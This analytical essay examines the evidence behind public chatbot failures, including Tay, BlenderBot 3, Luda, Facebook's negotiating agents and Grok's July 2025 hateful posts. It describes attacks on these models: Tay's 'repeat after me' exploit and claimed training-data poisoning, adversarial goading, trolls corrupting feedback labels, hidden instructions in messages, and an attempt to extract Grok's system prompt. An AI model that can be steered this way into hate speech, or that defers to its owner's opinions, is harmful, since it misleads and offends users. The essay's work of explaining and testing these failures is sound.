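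For Tay, the find doesn't answer even the first of the four questions about suspect code. The rules were in ALICE's files, but Thomas acknowledged having no access to Tay's code and so couldn't check whether it contained them too.

Tay's public behavior is much better evidence, and using it doesn't require any ALICE file. The recorded exchanges show that ordinary users could reach a repeat function and that it ran during the failure. The function was also very likely the decisive cause of dictated tweets, because without the command nothing would have led Tay to post a user's exact sentence at that moment.

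The exchanges don't show how Microsoft built the function. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* noted years later that it was still unclear whether the function was built in or learned. A hand-written rule seems much more likely to me. Tay copied arbitrary new sentences word for word, which is easy for a rule but was hard for the text-generating networks of 2016 and impossible for a program that only looks up stored replies. Thomas also found that Tay had a fixed response to Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, so it evidently had some hand-written rules.

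### Was Tay toxic before launch?

In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity (writing as Smerity) blamed the data Microsoft had used to build the bot. Merity showed that one seemingly witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. Tay is unlikely to have learned that reply from its users on March 23, unless one of them happened to paste in the old tweet. Merity also suggested that Tay may have done no online learning at all.

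The duplicate is good evidence that Tay could repeat old material. It is weaker evidence about the offensive tweets, because the example was a joke. Merity wrote that most of the replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, would probably be near-copies of old posts, but gave no count. Outsiders cannot search the data because Microsoft described it only as "public data," a description that New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* criticizes.

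Merity also guessed that Tay used a recurrent neural network, which writes a reply one word at a time. I think the duplicate suggests a retrieval system instead, which chooses replies from a stored collection and so routinely produces exact copies. A recurrent network would have had to memorize the old tweet to reproduce it.

Merity pointed out another weakness, which involved no learning or dictation. When users sent Tay a photo, it added one of a small number of stock phrases. Rivas and colleagues mention that Tay captioned a picture of a Nazi leader "swag alert." Anyone could get such a result by choosing the right photo.

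### Replies that nobody dictated

The replies that users didn't dictate to Tay are the most useful evidence for telling the explanations apart. In the best-known case, a user asked Tay during an unremarkable chat whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism."

Thomas found a saved copy of the Twitter thread and conceded that no repeat command came before the reply. The reply looked to Thomas like a sentence that software had assembled from a large body of text, grammatical but factually wrong. Ottenheimer dismissed the example as a stretch by journalists who had 100,000 tweets to choose from. That is a fair reason to doubt that such replies were common, but the repeat command still can't explain this one.

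In other examples from The Verge, Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now," all within 15 hours. It praised Caitlyn Jenner in one reply and denied that she was a woman in another. Nobody had asked it to repeat either remark about Jenner. Tay would be likely to contradict itself if it was drawing on sentences by many people, but those people could have written them before the launch or on the day itself.

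| What Tay produced | Live learning from users | Repeat command | Material from before launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text that the same user had just dictated | Not needed | Explains it | Not needed |
| The Gervais reply | Possible | Ruled out, unless Tay reused text dictated earlier | Possible |
| Contradictory remarks about Jenner | Possible | Ruled out, with the same exception | Possible |
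| A copy of a month-old tweet | Very unlikely | Only if somebody dictated it | Explains it |
| A stock caption on a Nazi's photo | Not needed | Not involved | Explains it, if staff wrote the captions in advance |

An outsider with a full archive of the tweets could narrow this down. If the Gervais sentence, or one very like it, appeared online before March 23, it probably came from the original data. If it first appeared in a message to Tay that afternoon, online learning would be the better explanation. If it appeared nowhere else, Tay probably composed it, and the outsider would then need to find out where the material for it came from.

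The archive would also show when Tay began giving offensive replies that users had not dictated. Bad original training data should have produced some in the first hour, including to polite users, whereas abuse learned from users should have become more common during the day. The trend would be hard to interpret because the number of people asking Tay about Hitler was presumably rising too, so a fair comparison would need similar questions asked early and late.

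### What XiaoIce did with its users' conversations

Lee's post named XiaoIce, a related Microsoft chatbot in China that then had some 40 million users. Lee wrote that its success had led the company to wonder whether such an AI would work in a very different culture. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes XiaoIce's architecture in detail.

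XiaoIce's main chat component keeps a database of message-and-reply pairs. Microsoft first filled it with human conversations from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch in May 2014, the company added XiaoIce's own conversations with users, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018. By then, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from those conversations.

XiaoIce first rewrites each message to include missing context, for example by replacing "him" in "I don't like him" with the person's name. It then searches the database for up to 400 candidate replies. A ranking program scores each one for relevance, coherence and fit with XiaoIce's personality, and the system picks at random among those above a set score. If it finds no suitable reply, or if the user's message contains improper content, it uses a reply written by staff. In August 2017, with the fifth generation,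 Microsoft added a neural network that composes new replies. Earlier generations relied on retrieval.

If Tay had the same design, retrieval would explain Merity's month-old duplicate and the contradictory opinions. Users' abuse could also plausibly have reached strangers through a database of other people's chats. But Zhou and colleagues describe filters that remove inappropriate content before a pair enters the database, and they don't state how soon a new conversation can be used as a reply. If the delay was a week, users could not have taught Tay anything in 16 hours.

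XiaoIce also had more than 200 separate skills, most with hand-written rules and reply templates. A user could start one by typing a command such as "start tongue twister." The repeat function would have fit among these skills. The chat component, however, treated a reply that simply repeated the user's words as a fault and a sign to change the subject.

XiaoIce contained stored conversations with users, scripted commands and a large collection of text from the internet. Each corresponds to one of the explanations of Tay's failure, so XiaoIce's design makes all three more believable but gives little help in choosing among them.

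There are other reasons not to rely on it. Zhou and colleagues wrote more than two years after Tay's failure, about a system that Microsoft had kept changing. Their table of XiaoIce's generations first lists the United States in August 2016, five months after Tay, so they don't appear to count Tay as a release of XiaoIce. Lee called XiaoIce an inspiration for Tay but did not claim that they shared code. The probability of a match in the odds calculation is therefore low.

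XiaoIce makes the ALICE theory look a little less likely. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018), all at Microsoft, place ALICE among the early rule-based bots and say that systems built with AIML can't sustain a long conversation. They class XiaoIce as learning-based and want social chatbots to "continuously learn" from users. A team with access to XiaoIce's technology would have had little reason to build on ALICE, though an engineer might still have borrowed a rule or two.

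### What the developers said later, and what others made of it

Tay came out of FUSE, an experimental Microsoft lab directed by Lili Cheng, according to Fastco.Design. Bruner (2016) notes in *Lili Cheng on bot personalities* that Cheng discussed the bot's "fate and significance" on a podcast that September. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng*, she said the lesson was that "more thought needs to be given to the humans who use them." This is advice about designing bots, and it explains the mechanism of Tay's failure no more clearly than Lee did.

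The closest thing to an insider's technical account is an anonymous comment on Exploring Possibility Space. Its writer claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay at Microsoft Research and insisted that Tay was "a search engine" and had nothing to do with AI. That would fit a retrieval system like XiaoIce's, but nobody has confirmed who wrote the comment. Thomas replied by asking whether Tay had used ALICE and AIML. The next comment on the page was deleted by its author.

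Microsoft later endorsed the learning explanation, at least indirectly. Its *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalog of attacks on machine-learning systems. Microsoft had created the catalog with MITRE, a US research nonprofit. According to the "Tay Poisoning" entry on the catalog's *Case Studies Page*, Tay used its conversations as training data, and a coordinated group of users exploited that feedback loop.

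This could reflect inside knowledge, which is a reason to take it seriously. But the entry cites only Lee's post, which mentions neither poisoned training data nor a feedback loop. A later version of the catalog, copied on PromptRiskDB, adds that the attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset. Rivas and colleagues likewise write that Tay learned the phrases it was told to repeat. In 2016, Thomas made the same claim and withdrew it after failing to find an example.

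In 2025, researchers were still presenting Tay's online learning as settled fact. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) states that malicious users exploited weaknesses in Tay's "learning algorithm." *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) uses Tay as an example of deliberately poisoned training data and cites a New York Times article from the week of the failure. Thomas had listed the Times's coverage in 2016 and noted that it summarized articles in The Guardian and Business Insider.

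### What Tay's code and logs could settle

The public record shows that Tay had a working repeat command, that people used it to dictate many of Tay's worst tweets, and that some offensive replies had another source. There is also good evidence, though not proof, that Tay reused text from before its launch. The record doesn't establish that Tay learned anything from its users that day, or that any part of Tay came from ALICE.

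Microsoft could answer most of the remaining questions from the logs. If they recorded which component produced each reply, Microsoft could sort the 96,000 tweets into dictated, scripted, retrieved and newly composed ones, and replace Ottenheimer's "almost always" with a percentage. For retrieved replies, the most useful evidence would be the date on the stored text. A date before March 23 would suggest that the text came from the original data, while a date of March 23 itself would suggest that it came from the trolls.

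Even without logs, the code could rule out the online-learning explanation if it gave users' messages no way to affect replies to other people on the same day. If the code did allow this, confirming the explanation would still require finding a reply to a stranger that came from a troll's message.

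## Chatbots whose design was published: BlenderBot 3, Luda and Facebook's negotiating agents

When Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 made offensive remarks in August 2022, outsiders had much more evidence to examine than they had for Tay. Meta had published a technical report, the training code and the weights of two smaller versions, and it later released many of the bot's conversations. Tay's failure is usually explained by users teaching the bot to be offensive while it was running, and this evidence was enough to rule out that explanation for BlenderBot 3.

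### BlenderBot 3 stored conversations but did not learn from them live

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on August 5, 2022. Three days later, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the bot had repeated stereotypes about Jews and claimed that Donald Trump was still president. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) reported that the bot's opinions of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ranged from "great and a very smart man" to "too creepy and manipulative."

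Hearing wrote that the bot "learns from conversations it has," which makes it sound like another Tay. Meta had encouraged this reading in its launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022), which said that the more people who talk to the model, "the more it learns from its experiences." But Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in a footnote to the technical report, also titled *BlenderBot 3*, that training happens "in successive large batches; the model is not updated online."

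The published design shows how BlenderBot 3 processes a user's message. Suppose someone asks the bot what it thinks of Zuckerberg. The model first decides whether to search the web and whether to consult its memory. If it decides to search, it writes a query, a search engine called Mojeek returns documents, and the model extracts a passage from them. Meta trained it to copy the passage word for word so that it would invent fewer facts. If it consults its memory, it picks one stored note. If it does neither, it picks a name or topic from the conversation to focus on. It then writes a reply based on the conversation and whatever it has gathered. One neural network performs every step except the search, and a code in its input indicates the current step.

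The model also writes the notes for its memory. In Shuster and colleagues' example, a user types "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" and the model stores "I have a black cat." Users could open a page showing the notes from their conversation. So BlenderBot 3 could adapt to one person, and Meta could train a later model on the saved conversations, but nothing in the design let one user's abuse change the bot's replies to other users that week.

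This conclusion depends on Meta's own account, because the code alone can't show how often a company retrains its model. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) supports that account. It describes how Meta collected conversations from the launch until November 17, 2022, and used them to train a separate model, BlenderBot 3x. Trolls could have changed the weights in the first weekend only if Meta had secretly departed from its published plan.

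Memory could still explain some replies if the user had said something offensive earlier, but it is unlikely to explain at least one of them. The Media Leader's *Meta's new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech* reproduces a tweet in which Wall Street Journal reporter Jeff Horwitz says that reply came from "a fresh browser and a brand new conversation."

### Search results, old training data and goading

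Web search is a plausible source for the remarks about Zuckerberg. The bot told the BBC that he "did a terrible job at testifying before congress," and Mobile Marketing Magazine's *BlenderBot3 on Zuckerberg* (2022) relays the BBC's suggestion that such answers may reflect opinions the bot found online. Search would also help explain the contradictions, since differently worded questions can lead to different pages. At the time, users could check this by clicking on a reply to see whether the bot had searched, its query, the document it selected and what it took from that document, so a screenshot of these details would have been much more informative than one of the reply.

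The other main possible cause is the model's weights. Meta built the largest version, which has 175 billion weights, on OPT-175B, an earlier model whose training data included a large collection of Reddit discussions. Shuster and colleagues tested the new model without its safety filters. At least one of three automatic tools flagged 1.1% of its replies to safe messages and 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages designed to provoke it. In another test with hateful messages, a classifier flagged 42.6% of its replies as offensive. The model could therefore produce offensive text before any member of the public had used it.

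Meyer also mentions that the bot claimed to be a Christian and a plumber. These claims may have come from a later stage of training, in which Meta used conversations between people to give the bot a personality. A model that imitates people will sometimes claim to have a religion and a job.

Users could also goad the bot within a single conversation, which requires no lasting change to the model. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as "adversarial" if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in it, and as "standard" otherwise. Paid crowdworkers who judged a sample found 0.59% of the bot's messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Adversarial conversations contained only 29% of the bot's messages, but at these rates they accounted for about 62% of the inappropriate ones. Goading was therefore probably important, but more than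 a third of the inappropriate messages came up in standard conversations. The split is rough, partly because the classifier used to sort the conversations was the same one that had failed to block the offensive replies.

That classifier was part of the failure too. Before showing a reply, the system checked it with the classifier and a list of keywords, and changed the subject if either flagged it, so an offensive reply reached a user only if both missed it. On public test sets, the classifier scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many unsafe messages it catches with how many of the messages it flags are actually unsafe. On the live conversations it scored 51. The lower score understates how well the classifier worked, because it had already blocked the unsafe replies it could recognize. However, Xu and colleagues raised the score to 98 by retraining it on examples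 from the live site.

User reports were a poor measure of how common inappropriate replies were. On August 8, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, announced that users had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. Crowdworkers put the overall rate at 1.1%, ten times as high. Individual flags were also unreliable, since crowdworkers rated 46% of the flagged replies as good.

### What learning from those users would have done

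Xu and colleagues also tested unfiltered learning from the public by adding everything users had typed to the training data of a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. A scoring model rated 82.9% of the bot's replies as good before this change and 79.0% afterward. When they instead used the scoring model to sort the bot's own replies into good and bad, and trained the bot to produce the good ones and avoid the bad ones, the share rated as good rose to 90.4%. The score measures general quality, so it doesn't show how much more offensive the unfiltered version became.

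Trolls can also corrupt a system through its feedback buttons. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), a companion study to the technical report, trained a safety classifier on labels from simulated users. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpful and 31% when half of them were trolls who mislabeled messages. The best defense, which considered each user's whole record, reduced the error rate to 12%. So the popular explanation describes a real danger for any chatbot that learns from its users, but it doesn't explain what BlenderBot 3 did that weekend.

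### Luda and the private chats

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, released its chatbot Luda around the end of 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Luda attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, and by early January 2021 people were complaining about its racist, homophobic and ableist language, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. As with Tay, the complaints alone don't show that users corrupted the chatbot.

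The best public evidence about Luda comes from the country's privacy regulator, which investigated for about 100 days. On April 28, 2021, it found eight violations of the data protection law and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900. Verdict reported that Scatter Lab had collected 9.4 billion KakaoTalk conversations from 600,000 people, through two of its other apps, and used them to train Luda without permission. (KakaoTalk is a messaging service. The figure works out at nearly 16,000 per person, so it presumably counts individual messages. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, gives 600,000 as the number of conversations.)

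People usually describe Luda as a retrieval system that drew on a store of real chats. If so, users could steer Luda toward a hateful sentence, but they could not have added one to the store unless Scatter Lab was also saving their messages there, as Microsoft did with XiaoIce. Billions of private messages would contain plenty of hateful sentences even if trolls added none. To rule out corruption by users, we would still need to know when Scatter Lab had last updated the store.

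The regulator's decision can't fill that gap. It concerned how the company handled personal data, so it is strong evidence of what went into Luda but very little evidence of why Luda gave a particular reply.

Verdict adds that training data containing names and other personal details ended up on GitHub. An outsider could search such a file for the exact wording of one of Luda's replies. A match on a long, unusual sentence would suggest that Luda had reused a private chat, but the file may not contain everything Luda could draw on. The search would also involve reading strangers' private messages, which is a good reason for a regulator to do it instead.

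### The agents that drifted from English

According to a popular story, Facebook shut down two chatbots in 2017 because they had invented their own language. The agents were a research project, not a public service, so no deployed system had failed. The case belongs here because the story is a public claim about a mechanism, and outsiders could check it using the paper, data and training code that Facebook released.

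*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that bargain over a few books, hats and balls. Both agents see the same items, but each has its own private values for them, which add up to 10 points. After they exchange messages, each agent outputs its version of the agreed division. If the two versions conflict, both agents score zero.

The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but accepted bad deals too readily. They then had two copies negotiate with each other, and used reinforcement learning to reward good results. In simplified form, each word an agent produced received the credit

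$$R_t = \gamma^{T-t}(r - \mu)$$

where $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ is the average score so far, $T$ is the length of the dialogue, $t$ is the word's position in it, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. If an agent scores 8 points when the average is 5, the last word gets a credit of 3 and a word 20 places earlier gets about 1.1. Training makes words with positive credit more likely and words with negative credit less likely.

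This formula does not reward the agents for using English. When both agents were learning, each could adjust to the other's odd phrasing, and neither had to remain intelligible to a person. The slides for Lewis's talk *Deal of No Deal?* include lines such as "i can i i everything else" and "balls have a ball to me to me to me," with "to me" repeated many more times.

Lewis and colleagues responded by letting only one agent learn and freezing the other after it had been trained to imitate people. Because the frozen agent had learned only from human dialogues, gibberish was unlikely to get a good deal out of it. They also trained the learning agent on the human dialogues again after every four rounds of reinforcement. The paper describes this as an ordinary design choice and mentions no shutdown. Facebook also published the code for training more such agents, which it would have been unlikely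 to do if it had been alarmed by what they had invented.

The changes kept the agents usable but did not completely stop the drift. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human sentences, rose from 5.47 after imitation to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. Lewis and colleagues point out that some of this increase may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English. Repeating the same demand worked well against the frozen partner, but people found it irritating and often walked away. In negotiations with people, the imitation agent reached a deal 76.5% of the time and the reinforced agent 67.3%.

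It is doubtful that the strange text was a language. The repetitions would have to carry meaning, for example if saying "to me" five times instead of three changed what the partner offered. Lewis and colleagues report no such test and give no figures for the run in which both agents learned. The repetition could equally be a pattern that training reinforced by accident.

An outsider could test this by letting both agents learn, then varying the number of repetitions and checking whether the deals change. The instructions in a public fork of Facebook AI Research's *end-to-end-negotiator* start both agents, Alice and Bob, from the same imitation model and save one reinforced model, so the experimenter would have to change the code to make Bob learn too. The instructions also set the reinforcement learning rate to 0.2, while the paper gives 0.1. Lewis's slides describe the method as sensitive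 to such settings, so anyone trying to reproduce the original drift should test both rates.

### The three cases by the four questions

| Mechanism claim | Present | Reachable | Active | Decisive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlenderBot 3 learned from trolls while running | No, according to the technical report | No | No | No |
| BlenderBot 3 repeated something from the web | Yes | Yes, when the model chose to search | Visible to the user for each reply | Untested; requires a rerun without search |
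| BlenderBot 3's weights already favored offensive replies | Yes, in tests without filters | Yes | Probably, in some replies | Untested; requires the same rerun |
| Luda reused hateful lines from private chats | Private chats went into its training | Yes, if it used retrieval | Requires matching a reply to a chat | Untested |
| The negotiating agents drifted because both were learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Facebook's experiments | Probably; the code allows a rerun |

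The entry for the negotiating agents is only "probably" because the researchers adopted two safeguards, the frozen partner and the repeated training on human dialogues. They say they froze the partner because letting both agents learn had caused the drift, but they don't report how each safeguard works alone. An outsider could test this by switching off one safeguard at a time in the released code.

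BlenderBot 3 is harder to rerun faithfully. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 3*, the project's download page, offers the 3-billion and 30-billion-parameter models to anyone, but the 175-billion-parameter model only on request. The smaller models are poor substitutes. In the test with hateful messages, the classifier flagged 13.9% of the 3-billion-parameter model's replies, about a third of the rate for the largest model, so a polite answer from the smallest model would be weak evidence of how the version that made the news behaved. Even someone with the largest model's weights would have to supply their own search engine, which would not return the pages that Mojeek found in August 2022.

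## Published prompts and feed code: Grok and X

Since May 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI has posted the system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, on GitHub. The prompts give outsiders one useful piece for rerunning Grok. The social network X, which merged with xAI in March 2025, has also published code for its feed. The operator decides what to publish and when, so the public copy of the prompts or feed code may differ from what its servers are running.

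### The edit that came before the repository

X users can summon Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. On May 14, 2025, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours. xAI then announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

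The replies started and stopped suddenly, kept to one theme in varied wording, and appeared under almost any post, which fits a prompt edit well. But xAI started the repository after the incident, so its history can't confirm the edit.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers and found that only xAI and Anthropic disclosed the prompts of their leading systems. At the time, xAI's repository held separate prompts for the @grok bot, the Grok app and several other uses. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

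### Five days in July

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly." On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." The order of events between those dates is some of the best evidence about the cause.

| Pacific time | Event | In the public repository? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 4 to 6 | Grok repeats antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood | No new lines yet |
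| Sunday, July 6, 4:01 p.m. | xAI publishes a line about "politically incorrect" claims | Yes |
| Monday, July 7, about 11 p.m. | A software update starts adding old instructions to the bot's prompt | No |
| Tuesday, July 8, morning | xAI notices the bot's replies and starts investigating | No |
| Tuesday, July 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI switches the bot off on X | No |
| After Tuesday's posts | Readers notice that xAI has deleted Sunday's line | Yes |
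| Saturday, July 12 | xAI's post-mortem reveals the old instructions | No |

*xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* gives the time of Sunday's change to the minute, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports an expert's view that the change happened on Monday.

xAI's explanation changed during the week, much as Microsoft's had after Tay. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday, according to PolitiFact, the Grok account blamed "an earlier model iteration." On Wednesday, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts." PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes a further explanation from Musk, "a system prompt regression." The apology that Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported on Saturday blamed a system update.

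### What xAI said had happened

The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the post-mortem, in which xAI traced the failure to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot," meaning software that handles a request before the bot does. Monday night's update made this software append a block of outdated instructions to the bot's prompt. The update was active for 16 hours, which matches the time between 11 p.m. and the shutdown at 3:13 p.m.

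xAI ran ablations on the instructions and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another told it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its other values and reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

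So the fault began in the harness and affected the bot's behavior through the prompt. Most of the earlier explanations are consistent with this. An update could bring back old instructions, which Musk could call a prompt regression, and those instructions could make the bot too eager to agree with users. The exception is "an earlier model iteration," because the post-mortem describes the fault as independent of the language model. That phrase came from the Grok account, which mostly posts text that the chatbot generates, so it deserves little weight.

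An ablation is the right way to test whether a line was decisive, but xAI didn't state how many posts it tested, how often each version of the prompt produced a hateful reply, or whether it removed the lines one at a time. The last detail matters because if any two of the three lines were enough to cause the behavior, removing only one wouldn't stop it, and the test would wrongly suggest that none of them contributed.

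xAI also reported replaying the posts and threads that had triggered bad replies, after deleting the instructions, to check that the problem had gone. That is stronger evidence than complaints fading, but outsiders have only the company's word for the result.

### Two similar lines, one of them public

Before the post-mortem, many people blamed the line that xAI had published on Sunday, which told Grok that it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," provided they were well substantiated. On July 10, the developer and blogger Simon Willison guessed in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that this line and another about media bias had caused the problem. Willison added a correction two days later, noting that xAI had blamed different instructions, including a line about people who are "politically correct" that appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

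This explains why accurate reports about the repository seem to conflict. Some say it contained the revealing line and others say the production changes never appeared there, but they are referring to different lines.

*xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the prompts xAI first released in May described Grok as "extremely skeptical." The old block that caused trouble in July contained the same phrase. This gives some support to xAI's description of the block as outdated, and the block may be older than the repository. The shared phrase doesn't explain why code that could add such a block was still in service.

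The timing suggests that the published prompt line was not the only cause. xAI published the line about 31 hours before Monday night's update, but the worst posts came on Tuesday. However, xAI updated the repository by hand, so the line could have gone live before or after it appeared on GitHub.

xAI later put the line back, which provides better evidence. *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reports that the company removed it only briefly, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* dates its return to July 15. If the line alone had been enough to cause the Hitler posts, they should have resumed when it returned, but The Decoder's chronology lists no second round of them. Other changes could also explain this, since xAI had launched a new model, Grok 4, and said it was blocking hate speech before Grok could post it.

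*No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an observer who noticed that xAI had also removed lines in Sunday's commit telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results. People who looked only for incriminating additions may have missed this. A bot that treats hateful posts as reliable sources could produce hateful output without any instruction to be offensive.

### Was it the model?

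If xAI's account is meant to cover the whole episode, it fails to explain the remarks about Hollywood. Grok made them before Sunday evening, so Monday's update can't have caused them. Something else was already different that weekend. It might have been Sunday's prompt lines, if they were live before xAI published them, a change in the sources Grok retrieved, or the improvement Musk had announced on Friday. thezvi quotes a user who saw that the public prompts hadn't changed and suspected retrieval.

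Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the deleted line, but said nobody could be certain without seeing the training data. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he compared relying on one line of a prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric to "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape." He spoke before the post-mortem, so he was judging the public line.

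The main evidence against a general change in the model is that the private Grok tab reportedly behaved normally while the public bot did not. xAI also said no other service using its models was affected. This suggests the cause was specific to the bot, such as its prompt, its harness or a separately trained version of the model. Outsiders couldn't rule out a separately trained version because they couldn't check whether both services ran the same weights.

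The effect of a prompt change can also depend on a weakness the model already had. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, argued that a small prompt edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism, so blaming the edit alone understates xAI's responsibility. Bicking was responding to the first theory about the public lines, but his argument applies equally to the old block. The argument is easy to test roughly by giving the block to several models and comparing their replies. If only Grok produced hateful replies, the model would be part of the cause even though nobody had changed it that week.

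One widely shared thread also weakens the claim that Grok merely reflected its users. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out on Bluesky that Grok introduced antisemitism into the thread, which had no earlier bigoted posts, and continued while several users objected. But thezvi warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received.

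On this evidence, Monday's update is the most likely trigger for Tuesday's escalation. The model's low resistance and the lack of an effective filter probably made it much worse. The weekend's posts need another explanation.

### Running the old prompts again

The New York Times came closest to an outside reproduction. Its reporters used xAI's API, which lets other software call the model, and supplied system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They asked 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, the model declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the July 6 prompt.

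By July 11, the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. Someone who read only the new instructions would probably have missed the leftward shift. A business version of Grok without the public bot's instructions gave more neutral answers to the same questions.

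This is good evidence that the published prompts could change Grok's politics without retraining. It doesn't reproduce the events of July 8, because the questions were about political opinions and the prompts didn't include the old block. The API is also an imperfect stand-in for the bot. The Future of Life Institute lists a prefix that xAI inserts before prompts sent through the API, and the bot on X received surrounding posts.

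A closer test would run four versions of Grok on threads from July 8: with Sunday's lines, with the old block, with both and with neither. Each version would need many runs, and half the threads should contain no earlier hateful posts. If the old block produced hateful replies only in threads that were already hateful, xAI's explanation would look right but wouldn't account for Johnston's example. The post-mortem supplies the instructions for this test, but the tester would also need the model running that week.

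### Grok 4's surname and Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the shutdown, and users soon found two new problems. According to an xAI statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When someone asked what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what Musk or xAI had said.

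The surname problem grew out of the July 8 failure. Grok's posts had become a meme, which then turned up in search results, and Grok repeated it as its answer. Grok's earlier output thus affected its later output without any retraining. The July 8 fault came from instructions and the surname fault came from search, but a person who saw only the answer might have thought that the old fault was back.

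The searches for Musk's views were unusually easy to see because Grok displayed a log of its work. When asked to choose a side between Israel and Palestine in one word, it searched X for posts from Musk's account about the conflict. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the published prompt contained no instruction to do this. The prompt called for sources representing all sides. Willison's explanation was that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so treated Musk's opinion as relevant. Asking instead whom "one" should support produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

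The published prompt did not tell Grok 4 to consult its owner. If it matched the prompt in use, it ruled out the simplest accusation, that xAI had put such an instruction in the prompt. The instruction could still have been hidden elsewhere.

xAI's commits reveal how it tried to repair both problems. One told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later extended that rule to cover cases where a user asked it to search. A developer's comment in the published prompt added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works."

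The comment is better evidence of the cause than the new instructions are. A company can use a prompt to suppress a behavior that came from training, so a fix in the prompt doesn't mean the prompt was at fault. xAI's developers apparently thought the model itself needed fixing. But neither commit contains test results, so we can't tell from the repository how well the fixes worked.

Willison also described an attempt to get Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, to output its unpublished prompt. The refusal first looked deliberate, but later seemed like it might be a display bug. When some text did appear, Willison noted that Heavy might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching. A convincing prompt obtained this way may therefore belong to a different model.

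### Labels for Musk, Democrats and Republicans

X's feed is separate from the Grok chatbot, and people were arguing about it earlier. In March 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, published part of the code that selects posts for its "For You" feed. Readers quickly found labels marking whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a "power user," a Democrat or a Republican. Many took the labels as proof that the feed favored Musk.

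Code can use a label to measure a group or to boost it. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 posts that users see are by Musk. Measuring code adds 12 to a counter, and deleting the counter wouldn't change which posts users see. Boosting code might double the score of each of Musk's posts, which would push other posts out. A reader can tell the two apart by tracing the label through the program to see whether it is used to compute the score.

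Twitter's engineers replied that the labels were used only to collect statistics, so that they could check whether a change to the system favored one group. The company then removed the labels from the public code. This didn't show whether it had also removed them from the code on its servers, where the counting could have continued.

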